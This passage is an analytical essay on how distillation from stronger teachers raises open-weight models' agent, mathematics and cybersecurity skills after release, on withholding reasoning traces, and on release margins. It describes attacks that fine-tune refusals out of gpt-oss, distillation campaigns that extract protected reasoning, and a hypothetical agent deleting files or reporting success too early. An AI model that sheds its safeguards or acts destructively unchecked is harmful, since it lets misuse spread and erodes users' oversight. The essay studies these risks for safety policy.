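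AppWorld also gives the fairest comparison of the two teachers, since both supplied the same number of trajectories. Even when students trained on actions alone, which removes any difference in the quality of the summaries, Luna's students led by 17 points at 4B and 19 at 32B. Luna solves 89.3% of the test tasks and Qwen3.6-27B solves 60.7%, so here the better agent was also the better teacher. But *OpenThoughts-Agent* compared five teachers, and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best of them on the benchmarks, produced the worst student. The format of a trajectory may matter as much as who wrote it. Kopiczko and colleagues found that one unsuitable format left students trained on actions alone below their starting score with either teacher.

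The SWE-bench comparison is less even. The open teacher supplied 250 trajectories, successful or not, while Luna supplied 2,970, all successful. Luna's lead there could come largely from the extra data. Its SWE-bench scores also come from a single training run per student, whereas the other scores average three runs.

The low starting scores also need careful interpretation. Kopiczko and colleagues measured Qwen3-32B at 5.8% on SWE-bench Verified, while *OpenThoughts-Agent* reports 29.1%, the better of its results from two harnesses. The untrained 32B model stopped after an average of 15 turns, compared with 44 for the open teacher, so it may have been abandoning tasks or reporting success too early. Some of its gain probably came from learning to keep working in one particular harness. The 4B model's starting score looks more reliable, since a separate measurement in *mini-coder* (Olmedo,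 2025) put its non-reasoning sibling at 4.0%.

Olmedo's figures are also evidence on whether distillation adds ability or brings out what a model already has. A 4B student trained on trajectories from an open 30B teacher solved 26.8% of SWE-bench Verified in one attempt and 60.2% in at least one of 100 attempts. With 100 attempts, the non-reasoning Qwen3 model of the same size solved 25.1%, about what the student solved in one and less than half of what it solved in 100. As with DeepSeek's large dataset in mathematics, the training seems to have extended what a model of this size could solve.

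### What the students took from the teacher

In *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko and colleagues shuffled the summaries, so that each accompanied the wrong step, to test whether their content contributed to the gain. The open teacher's 4B student fell from 34.5% to 23.0% on AppWorld and from 15.1% to 3.7% on SWE-bench. The student was therefore learning from the summaries' descriptions of each action, though on AppWorld it still did slightly better with shuffled summaries than with none.

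The students also relied on their own reasoning. Switching off reasoning in the 32B student trained on the open teacher's actions and summaries lowered its SWE-bench score from 21.7% to 5.1%. The same change lowered the untrained model's score by less than 2 points.

Retrofits made answers many times longer in mathematics, but on these agent tasks they made each turn's reasoning shorter. The 4B model wrote a median of 541 tokens of reasoning per turn on AppWorld before training, 219 after training on actions alone, and 49 after training on actions and summaries. Training on the teacher's full reasoning brought the median to 70, close to the teacher's 66. That student also copied the teacher's phrasing, beginning 85% of its early reasoning sections with "The user", while the other students kept their own phrasing.

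Training on agent tasks only slightly reduced performance on other tasks. The 4B model scored 74.7% on AIME 2025 before this training and 73.3% after training with the open teacher's summaries. To limit the loss, the researchers mixed in some of the model's own earlier answers to unrelated questions and penalised the student for drifting from them. Without that penalty, training on the teacher's full reasoning lowered the AIME score to 68.9%. When they took the earlier answers from AppWorld itself, the agent gains mostly disappeared, because the penalty then preserved the behaviour that training was supposed to change.

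### On-policy distillation

All of these students trained on text that a teacher wrote. In on-policy distillation the student writes, and the teacher scores every token. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025, sets out a simple version. The penalty for a token is:

penalty = log p_student(token | text so far) − log p_teacher(token | text so far)

The average of this quantity over text the student writes is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence behind SFT uses the same two probabilities with their roles exchanged, and averages over the teacher's text instead.

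In the invented trace from the first section, suppose the student writes "The" after "That gives 60." The student gave "The" a probability of 0.7, but the teacher would give it 0.05. The penalty is log(0.7 / 0.05), or 2.64, so training makes "The" less likely at that point. If the student instead writes "Wait", which it gave a probability of 0.02 and the teacher would give 0.6, the penalty is −3.40, which acts as a reward. The scores apply to situations the student reaches itself, including those that follow its own mistakes, so they directly address exposure bias.

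Thinking Machines gives a real example in which the student treated a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher's scores penalised the tokens that began the wrong line of thought, but not the wrong final answer, because it followed predictably from what came before.

For the main experiment, Thinking Machines first trained Qwen3-8B-Base, a pretrained-only model, with SFT on 400,000 examples from OpenThoughts3. This brought its AIME 2024 score to 60%. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised the score to 70%. The teacher was Qwen3-8B, Alibaba's finished model of the same size, which worked slightly better as a teacher than Qwen3-32B.

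Thinking Machines extrapolates that SFT alone would need about 2 million examples to reach 70%. On-policy distillation needed about a ninth of the extra computation if the examples already exist, and about a thirtieth if a teacher model has to generate them. The saving depends on that extrapolation, and SFT on better traces may do more than it predicts. NVIDIA's 7B student reached 84.7% with SFT on 5 million examples. A gain of 10 points is also only three AIME problems. Alibaba's own results, which Thinking Machines reproduces from the Qwen3 technical report, also favor on-policy distillation.

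| Training after a first round of distillation | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | 55.6 | – |
| RL | 67.6 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation scored higher than RL with a tenth of the GPU-hours. RL has to discover good strategies by trial and error, while a student can learn them quickly from a teacher that already uses them. In another experiment, Thinking Machines trained a model with RL and then distilled the result into the original model, which took a seventh to a tenth as many steps as the RL.

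The penalty depends on the teacher's probabilities for the student's text, so a closed service that returns only its own text can't be the teacher. For now, someone retrofitting a model can use on-policy distillation with the best open teachers but has to fall back on SFT with the best closed ones.

Not every open teacher will work. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* found that the student and teacher need compatible ways of thinking, and that the teacher must have abilities the student hasn't already encountered in training. Thinking Machines tested the method on mathematics and a company assistant, so its results don't show how well it works on tasks with dozens of turns.

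### How far behind the students remain

Luna's students are still much weaker than Luna. On SWE-bench Verified, Luna solved 88.2% of the tasks, while its 32B student solved 35.2% and its 4B student 27.8%. The students are also less reliable than they appear from their AppWorld scores. AppWorld's test tasks come in 56 groups of three related tasks, and the 4B student completed all three in only 31% of the groups, compared with 82% for Luna.

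Qwen3.6-27B, which Alibaba released in April 2026, is a better comparison for someone choosing a small open model. Under the same conditions and without any of this training, it solved 60.7% of AppWorld, close to the 59.1% that Luna's 32B student solved. On SWE-bench Verified it scored 69.3%, nearly twice the score of Luna's 32B student. Alibaba Cloud reports 77.2% under its own conditions. Kopiczko and colleagues also trained a separate student for each test.

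Newer small models have widened the gap. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder test, Ahmad and colleagues' best student scored 36.8%. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *阿里开源Qwen3.8-27B，270亿参数模型编程能力超越Qwen3.7-Plus* (2026), gives scores of 53.5% for Qwen3.6-27B and 61.7% for its successor, Qwen3.8-27B, released in August 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* page ranks the newer model first of 135 open models in its size class. Faisal's *Thinking Machines Ships Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) reports that Inkling 2 Mini, a 26B model Thinking Machines released in November, beats Qwen3.8-27B on coding tests.

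For a developer setting a release margin, the rise in score matters more than the remaining gap. The 4B model's released weights did not change between August 2025 and November 2026, but training on 270 trajectories from a teacher that did not exist when the model was released raised its AppWorld score more than sixfold.

Methods other than distillation can also add agent skills after release. The software company Cognition gave Inkling-Small, a much larger open model from Thinking Machines, a further stage of general training followed by RL. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2 Flash* (2026) reports that the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 rose from 0.9% to 20.0%. Cognition has not released the new weights for open download. Citing cyber risk, it plans to share them with selected companies and researchers.

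## OpenAI's cybersecurity experiment and the withholding of traces

GPT-5.6 Luna's students became much better agents without seeing Luna's full reasoning. They might have improved further with it, but only OpenAI could run that comparison. OpenAI published a comparison of this kind for cybersecurity in *Combatting adversarial distillation* on 20 November 2026. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), gives the scores.

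### Full reasoning against summaries

The teacher was an "Astra-class" model, meaning one at the level of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. It worked on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI trained two copies of the same student on this work, one with the teacher's full reasoning and the other with only the summaries that users see. It then gave both copies a light round of RL that rewarded correct answers.

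OpenAI tested the students on two cybersecurity benchmarks, ExploitBench and SEC-bench Pro. ExploitBench measures how far a model can exploit known weaknesses in software such as browser components. OpenAI also varied the thinking budget, a limit on how much the student could write while reasoning, from about 16,000 to about 520,000 tokens.

| Test | Stage | Thinking budget | Summaries | Full reasoning | Difference |
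|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | before RL | 520,000 | 13.9 | 20.3 | 6.4 |
| ExploitBench | after RL | 520,000 | 26.2 | 36.0 | 9.8 |
| ExploitBench | after RL | 16,000 | 18.0 | 13.6 | −4.4 |
| SEC-bench Pro | before RL | 520,000 | 1.5 | 13.3 | 11.8 |
| SEC-bench Pro | after RL | 520,000 | 30.6 | 38.4 | 7.8 |

At the largest budget, the student trained on full reasoning scored higher on both tests than the student trained on summaries, before and after RL. After RL, the summary-trained student still reached 73% of the full-reasoning student's score on ExploitBench and 80% on SEC-bench Pro. It also scored higher than the full-reasoning student had before RL.

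Testing a student straight after distillation can be misleading. The student trained on summaries scored only 1.5% on SEC-bench Pro, which suggests that it had learned almost nothing from them, but light RL raised its score to 30.6%. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) report in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that after RL, students trained without the full hidden traces can improve as much as students trained with them. OpenAI's students trained without the full traces did not catch up with those trained with them, but OpenAI used only a little RL, and on a different kind of task.

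On ExploitBench, raising the budget from 16,000 to 520,000 tokens added 22 points to the full-reasoning student's score and 8 to the other student's. Full reasoning apparently taught the student to use a long period of thought. With a small budget, it may have run out of tokens before it finished. This limit gives defenders little protection, since someone looking for a serious software weakness can usually let the model think for longer.

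OpenAI concludes that full reasoning, leaked in bulk, can pass on skills beyond the tasks it came from, even when those tasks were permitted, and that protecting it therefore limits the transfer of capability. The results support the second conclusion better than the first. They include no score for the student before training, so they don't show how much the defensive work raised its ability to exploit software. They also include no score for a copy trained with RL alone, and RL might account for much of what the summary student achieved. The evidence for the second conclusion is the gap between the two students, which doesn't depend on either missing score.

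The gap was measured with only one student model and one training procedure, though OpenAI says it will test others. Earlier experiments give reason to expect different results, because the best kind of trace varied with the student's size and family, and in *CoT-Proxy* training on an open teacher's summaries worked better than training on its full reasoning. Full traces are also longer than summaries, so some of their advantage may come from the amount of training rather than the content of the hidden reasoning.

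### Why closed developers show summaries

OpenAI has hidden its models' reasoning since o1. Google still displayed Gemini's reasoning when the s1 team collected traces from it, but companies now typically obscure reasoning, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* defines protected reasoning as the model's internal record for working through a task. The record can contain information the final answer leaves out, and it can help others reproduce the model's abilities. Hiding it removes most of the text a student model could train on.

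The developers also give a safety reason for withholding traces. A closed model may refuse to help with an attack or a dangerous pathogen, but a student trained on its traces can learn the underlying skill without the refusals. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) makes this argument and adds that the danger grows if someone then publishes the student's weights. The retests of DeepSeek's Llama student showed that the loss of safeguards is a real problem. But withholding traces also protects the companies from cheaper competitors, which would give them a reason to do it even if it did nothing for safety.

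OpenAI and Anthropic also restrict distillation in their terms of use. OpenAI restricts the use of its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic restricts training competing systems without permission, according to *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne. Neither company objects to all distillation. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that OpenAI offers business customers tools for it.

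OpenAI tightened its usage policy on the day it published the experiment. The new policy forbids using OpenAI's models, or their output, to help build a substitute for them by writing training data, grading or ranking answers, or selecting data. It also explicitly forbids attempts to extract protected reasoning. The rules apply even to people who do this work for someone else without training a model themselves.

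These rules restrict much more than copying a teacher's answers. The OpenThoughts team used GPT-4o-mini to rate the difficulty of its questions and another company's model to write the traces. Under the new policy, a team building a substitute for OpenAI's models could not use those models even to rate questions.

### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of breaking its terms through more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, made from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax and Moonshot mostly sought coding and agent skills. DeepSeek sought reasoning and also had Claude grade answers, and those grades can serve as rewards for RL. Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through evidence such as IP addresses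 and request metadata, but its post does not include those records.

The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI followed on 8 September with *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They accused the same companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but object to its scale and to companies gaining access in breach of the terms of use. They advise American developers to detect suspicious use, share intelligence, and subtly alter their models' responses to suspected distillers.

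The agencies accuse DeepSeek of distilling American models to train V3 and R1, the teacher in many of the retrofits described so far. If they are right, R1's students learned partly from American models, indirectly. The agencies' list of source models includes GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could have influenced the original R1, but also Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which can't have because they came out after R1's release in January 2025. DeepSeek says the OpenAI answers in V3's pretraining data got there by accident.

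Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in July, at talks with the US Commerce Department in Chengdu. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese officials were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. After the advisory, China's foreign ministry urged the US not to make "unfounded accusations or smears" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral method that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard. It also promised countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies, the state-run *Global Times* reported (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

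The ministry had said in July that many American companies distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). At least some of them did. NVIDIA trained its OpenReasoning-Nemotron students on R1-0528's output, and Interconnects' *The distillation panic* describes NVIDIA's Nemotron models as largely distilled from Chinese open-weight models. But DeepSeek had published R1-0528's weights for anyone to use, whereas the US agencies allege that Chinese companies used proxies to get around restrictions on closed models. The Chinese reply is right that distillation is normal, which the agencies don't dispute, but it doesn't address their complaint about access.

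It is also unclear how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. The US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with those developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The published experiments can't settle this, because they measure how much a given base model improves after training on traces, and the gap between countries depends on much more. Interconnects adds that outputs from another model often go through several stages of data processing before training, which makes that model's contribution hard to isolate.

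On 30 September, OpenAI announced that it had disrupted a campaign in July to extract its models' protected reasoning. It blamed people working for Moonshot for a core part of the activity but, as Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, published no technical evidence for this. Withholding reasoning has not fully prevented its extraction, although the companies have since strengthened their protections. In OpenAI's tests, simulated attempts to obtain the reasoning behind earlier answers succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra's original protections and 0.2% of the time against those of GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that new methods have cut the amount of data distillers collect by 90 to 99%.

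### What withholding can still prevent

Reasoning traces would still be widely available if the closed companies hid all of theirs. Anyone can download R1, QwQ-32B, gpt-oss-120b or Qwen3.6-27B, run it on any question, and save the full output. No company can cut off access to a downloaded model or limit how many questions people run on it. OpenThoughts and others have also published large sets of traces. Withholding therefore came too late to prevent much in competition mathematics, where models trained on open models' traces already score highly.

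Withholding traces matters more where closed models are still well ahead, because open models can't produce traces for tasks they can't do. Cybersecurity may be such an area, though open models are improving there too. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the open-weight GLM-5.3, from Z.AI, had more than twice its predecessor's ability to write attack code, according to 日本時事新聞. Withholding can delay the spread of cybersecurity skills until an open-weight model matches today's best closed one, after which anyone can generate full traces at that level. The delay is useful if software makers use it to fix the weaknesses that such a model could find.

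During that delay, a distiller can still train on the closed model's visible output, which taught Luna's students a great deal. For someone with access to both kinds of teacher, hiding the reasoning removes only the student's additional gain over training on visible output, which was 8 to 10 points at the largest budget in OpenAI's experiment.

OpenAI could measure the value of withholding traces more directly by training a third copy of the student on the best open-weight teacher's full traces for the same tasks. If that copy scored about 36% on ExploitBench, as the student trained on Astra's full traces did, hiding Astra's reasoning would prevent very little. If it scored well below the summary student's 26%, Astra's summaries would be helping a student more than the open-weight teacher's full traces could, and withholding Astra's full traces would still keep a student from gaining another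 10 points.

Withholding traces also makes large-scale distillation more expensive. A company that needs thousands of accounts and is likely to lose them pays more for each example than one that can collect traces freely. The added cost matters less when a small set of examples is enough, as it was for s1 and for Luna's AppWorld students.

Closed companies withhold their models' reasoning traces, but this is a weak reason for a developer to accept a smaller safety margin when releasing an open-weight model. The developer can't control how long the traces will stay hidden, and traces from open models are available anyway. Worst-case testing before release should therefore include training the model on the best available traces, and the developer should expect better ones later.

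### Users who need to check the reasoning

Hiding traces also affects people who have no interest in distillation. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that users pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to trace what an agent did and why. O'Shei concedes that a model's written reasoning isn't always reliable, but argues that it often contains the first sign that an agent has gone wrong. Someone who sees that sign may be able to stop the agent before it does something destructive, such as deleting files.

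The objection is strongest for long agent tasks, where a user can't easily judge each action on its own. A command to delete a folder might be routine cleanup or the result of a misunderstanding, and the reasoning may show which. A summary can help, but the user has to trust that it includes any important doubt or mistake. The company can inspect the full reasoning, but it knows the user's business less well and may not notice that the model has misread an instruction.

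Better summaries would meet part of the objection, but a company can't make its summaries much more informative for users without making them more useful to distillers. Users need accurate descriptions of each step to check an agent, and the shuffled summaries in *CoT-Proxy* showed that such descriptions are also good training data.

The new protections also have drawbacks for developers. In OpenAI's newer models, if a developer's software changes an earlier part of a conversation, for example by shortening a tool's output, the system discards the reasoning that came after it. The model then has to reason again, which takes more time and money and can make the answer worse. Anthropic says its defences block fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, but it charges for blocked requests and has asked some developers to change their software. OpenAI's report gives no comparable error rate.

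Users who must see the full reasoning can run an open-weight model, whose traces nobody can withhold, though they may have to accept a weaker model. The more users do so, the more demand there will be for open models.

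## What a release margin has to cover: the gpt-oss test and after

The record of retrofits gives some idea of how wide a release margin has to be.

### The margin as an inequality

Let T be the level of capability that a developer judges dangerous, C the capability it measures at release, and G(t) the largest gain that anyone has added to the weights t months later. The model and the students trained from it stay below the dangerous level only while

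C + G(t) < T

The release margin, T − C, has to be larger than G(t). G(t) can rise but not fall, because copies of the weights and of any students remain in circulation. A margin that is large enough at release can therefore be too small later, even if the developer does nothing more.

The AIME 2024 scores of the Qwen2.5 models show how this could happen. Suppose a score of 60% marked the dangerous level. A developer testing the 7B instruction-tuned model in September 2024 would have measured 15%, leaving a margin of 45 points.

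| Date | Best 7B score | Gain since release, G(t) | Distance from 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 15.0 | 0 | 45.0 below |
| January 2025 | 55.5 | 40.5 | 4.5 below |
| June 2025 | 69.0 | 54.0 | 9.0 above |
| July 2025 | 84.7 | 69.7 | 24.7 above |

(The January student came from the mathematics version of the 7B model, whose own instruction-tuned version scored 16.7%.)

The margin was just large enough to cover the model trained on DeepSeek's reasoning traces, but it was no longer enough nine months after release. The 32B model started only 2.5 points higher, but the first version of it trained on DeepSeek's traces scored 72.6%, so the 32B model would have crossed the line within four months.

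Training on the best traces available in November 2024 would have given a developer little warning of how large a margin it needed. Huang and colleagues' 72B student, trained that month on o1's solutions, scored only about 13 points higher than Alibaba's own version. Doubling that gap to be safe would have given a margin of 26 points, but the 7B model needed a margin of 70.

Even so, a developer can reduce the uncertainty by trying to improve the model before release. C then includes the gains already possible, and the margin only has to cover later ones. Developers' published policies give little detail on how they do this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 25% for its treatment of improvements made after training. That developer's framework mentions a "safety buffer", but doesn't specify which improvements the buffer covers or how the developer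 forecast them. The assessment adds that reasoning models need particular attention, because users can often make them more capable by letting them use more computation to answer.

### Why points on AIME are not points of risk

Developers define dangerous levels by what people could do with a model, not by a score such as 60% on a mathematics exam. In biology, OpenAI's "High" level means a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Tests can only measure this help approximately, so both T and C are uncertain.

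Gains also differ between subjects. From September 2024 to July 2025, the best score from the 32B Qwen2.5 model rose by 72 points on AIME 2024 but by only 24 on GPQA. Making a biological weapon depends on specific facts and laboratory skill, which mathematical traces don't teach. Skill at mathematics doesn't guarantee skill at cyberattacks either. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), gpt-oss-120b scored 92.5% on AIME 2025 without tools but could not complete any of five simulated network attacks unaided.

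Equal gains in a score can also have different practical effects. In a long job where a single error ruins the result, making each step a few percentage points more reliable can double the chance of finishing. If a model always fails a task because it lacks one piece of knowledge, a large gain in general reasoning may not help.

A developer therefore can't use the mathematics results to decide how many points of margin to leave in biology or cybersecurity. The results do show that gains after release can be large and that a test at release can miss most of them. To estimate gains in dangerous skills, a developer has to train the model on those skills or on harmless tasks that resemble them.

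### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before publishing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, a method called malicious fine-tuning. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment. Earlier open releases had usually come with figures on how often the model refused unsafe requests, but those figures are weak evidence about a version that someone has retrained.

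OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could not build a comparable model from scratch but could train an existing one substantially further. They trained gpt-oss mostly with reinforcement learning, using the software OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

The first step was to train the model not to refuse, by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. This cut refusals to nearly zero without harming its general abilities.

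For biology, the researchers trained gpt-oss to browse the web as it reasoned, and gave it questions from public and internal biology datasets. In early experiments, it was furthest from expert level at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so they had OpenAI's o3 insert errors into published procedures and trained gpt-oss to find them.

The table compares the fine-tuned model with o3 and with three open models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

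| Biology test | Expert score | Reached expert score? | Against o3 | Against open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | no | 1 point higher | about level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published procedures | 54% | no | lower | slightly above R1-0528 |
| Long written answers on biological threats | 20% | yes | lower | no clear difference |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | no | lower | clearly higher |

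The one-point lead over o3 means little. OpenAI's model card, which reports tests of the final release instead of a slightly earlier version, ranks o3 first on that test. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) puts gpt-oss 1.2 points behind o3. SecureBio, a non-profit that assesses biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 with browsing.

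gpt-oss's lead over other open models is probably overstated, because the researchers did not fine-tune those models or give most of them a browser. Most of gpt-oss's improvement came from removing refusals and adding browsing.

The cybersecurity training used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a program or system to find a hidden piece of text. The model worked in a terminal with standard security tools and could search the web, except for sites with solutions. Its score on professional-level challenges kept out of training rose slightly, within the margin of error, to 3 points below o3's. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

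Most of the failures occurred because the model managed its time badly, misused tools, or abandoned promising approaches too soon. They had little to do with security knowledge.

Wallace and colleagues also tried something close to a retrofit. They ran a precursor of o3 on some of the training challenges and fine-tuned gpt-oss on its successful attempts. This did not improve gpt-oss, even when the model first reworded the attempts in its own style. GPT-5.6 Luna's students, by contrast, made large gains, probably because Luna was far stronger than they were, while o3 itself scored only a few points higher than gpt-oss. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what a much stronger teacher could add.

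Repeated attempts helped more, but only in very large numbers. The researchers fitted this curve to the model's results on the professional challenges:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α accounts for attempts tending to fail together. Attempts are independent if α is 1, and repeated attempts help less as α gets smaller. The curve predicts that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of them. That many attempts would probably expose an attacker working on a live system, but someone searching public code for weaknesses could make that many. The curve also suggests that the model can already find many of the solutions, but very unreliably, and training on traces can make such an ability more dependable.

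OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High level in either field, even after this training. OpenAI also judged that releasing the model was unlikely to significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models, because on most tests another open model already scored about as well. It published the weights on 5 August 2025.

METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI reported adopting 9 of its 17 recommendations. METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance but did not tell METR what they were. Outsiders therefore know roughly what C was but not T, so they can't calculate the margin.

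### Teachers that did not exist yet

The study was a thorough test of what was possible in August 2025. Few attackers would have had better RL methods or a larger budget than OpenAI, although Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that more data and better agent software might have achieved more. The teacher was also close to the best available, but no test at the time could have included teachers released in 2026.

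Alibaba released Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 in the same month as gpt-oss. GPT-5.6 Luna later made the 4B model a far better agent, but worst-case training in the month of release could not have used it. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on agent tasks, so it may have less room to improve. Still, a better agent could help correct its main weaknesses in cybersecurity, such as giving up too soon. Before it was trained on a teacher's trajectories, the 32B Qwen3 model also tended to stop too early. Skills that depend on persistence and good use of tools are therefore especially likely to improve with later teachers.

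A developer can allow for future teachers in two ways. If it has a much stronger unreleased model, it can use that as the teacher, which shows what outsiders may be able to do once they have a comparable one. It can also train an open model from a year or two ago on today's best traces for security or biology tasks, and compare the result with what worst-case training achieved when the model was new. The difference is an estimate of G(t) over that period, which is useful only if teachers improve about as much in the next year as they did in the last. The Qwen2.5 scores provide a similar comparison for mathematics.

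### Lower thresholds for open release

In November 2026, Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety, and the Chinese developer Z.AI published a policy that starts from the same problem. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging a model by the most that a well-resourced actor could extract from it through fine-tuning, instead of by its behaviour at release. An open model's developer can't use monitoring and account bans to reduce some of the risk, as a closed model's developer can, so the framework treats an open model as crossing a danger threshold at a lower measured capability than a closed one.

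The framework distinguishes ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to a model developer's. It also explains that one capable group can be enough, because ordinary users don't need to retrain a model once a professional team has done so and published the result. OpenAI's test did not fully cover this situation. METR notes that its review excluded better-resourced actors, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and releases the new weights.

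Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. A model in the green zone can be released openly in full, but only if the risk is acceptable for likely modified versions as well as the original. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts or stages the release, for example by giving approved researchers access first. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. The decision also depends on how well society can withstand misuse, so the same model could become safer to release as defences improve.

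This is a more suitable standard than testing the released model alone, and a major open-weight developer helped write it. But the framework gives no figure for how much lower the threshold should be, and two of its rules fit poorly with how past retrofits turned out. It recommends lighter checks for models well below the closed frontier. Qwen2.5-7B was far below that frontier in September 2024, but the best student trained from it later matched much stronger models in mathematics. The framework also calls for new tests when training data, post-training methods or agent capabilities change materially, but it doesn't list the arrival of a much better teacher. A developer could reasonably count that as a change in post-training methods, though listing it explicitly would be better.

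### Removing knowledge before release

A developer can also try to make later gains smaller. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that had never seen certain biological knowledge would be harder to retrain. They pretrained several 6.9B models on 550 billion tokens, some on the full data and some on data with documents related to biological threats removed. They used less hazardous knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous information.

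The stricter version of the filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which was 8% to 9% of the data. In a milder version, a small language model checked some of these documents and kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text quickly undid those safeguards but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

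O'Brien and colleagues admit that this is not much training in absolute terms. Their attacks took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, or roughly $70 at the $2 per chip-hour used earlier. They expect good training data to be harder to obtain than computing time. The dataset they used for the attack, together with related datasets and tests, cost more than $200,000 to create, and truly dangerous data would be even harder to collect.

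Reasoning traces could weaken this protection if they cover the removed subject and come from a teacher that knows it, because they would contain both the missing facts and examples of how to use them. Such a teacher could also write training data far more cheaply than human experts. Traces about mathematics or general programming are unlikely to restore much because they contain few of the missing facts, and by Zhao and colleagues' argument, longer thinking can't supply those facts either. *Deep Ignorance* tested scientific text, not traces, so it doesn't show how many traces an attacker would need.

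An attacker may be able to supply the missing knowledge in the prompt instead of restoring it to the model. When the researchers put a relevant passage in the prompt, the filtered models could use it to answer questions. A safeguard added after pretraining blocked this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that both fine-tuned the model and supplied a passage. A model that reasons better should also make better use of such passages, so adding reasoning could increase the risk without teaching the model any of the missing facts.

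Weak filtering of pretraining data may achieve very little. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets when it pretrained gpt-oss, but the model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which had no such reduction. A model may be able to learn most of what a dataset contains from half of its documents.

Later experiments suggest that more thorough methods can help further. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that filtering resisted retraining better than a leading method for removing knowledge after pretraining, and that this advantage grew with model size. But larger models also needed less retraining, relative to their pretraining compute, to recover what filtering had removed. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) went beyond filtering by suppressing medical knowledge during pretraining. A 1B model trained this way needed more than 20 times as many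 tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone.

These experiments used small models, and none shows that the protection would last in models as large as today's leading open ones. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) still calls safeguarding open-weight models an unsolved problem. Filtering is also a poor fit for cybersecurity, because many of the skills needed to attack software also make a model useful for programming. Filtering can justify a narrower margin where harm depends on specialised facts, but not for every kind of harm.

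### How wide the margin should be

The case for a wide margin is that past gains have been large and a developer can't take back weights once they are published. Waiting too long is a mistake the developer can still correct by publishing. It therefore makes sense to allow for more improvement than the best current estimate suggests.

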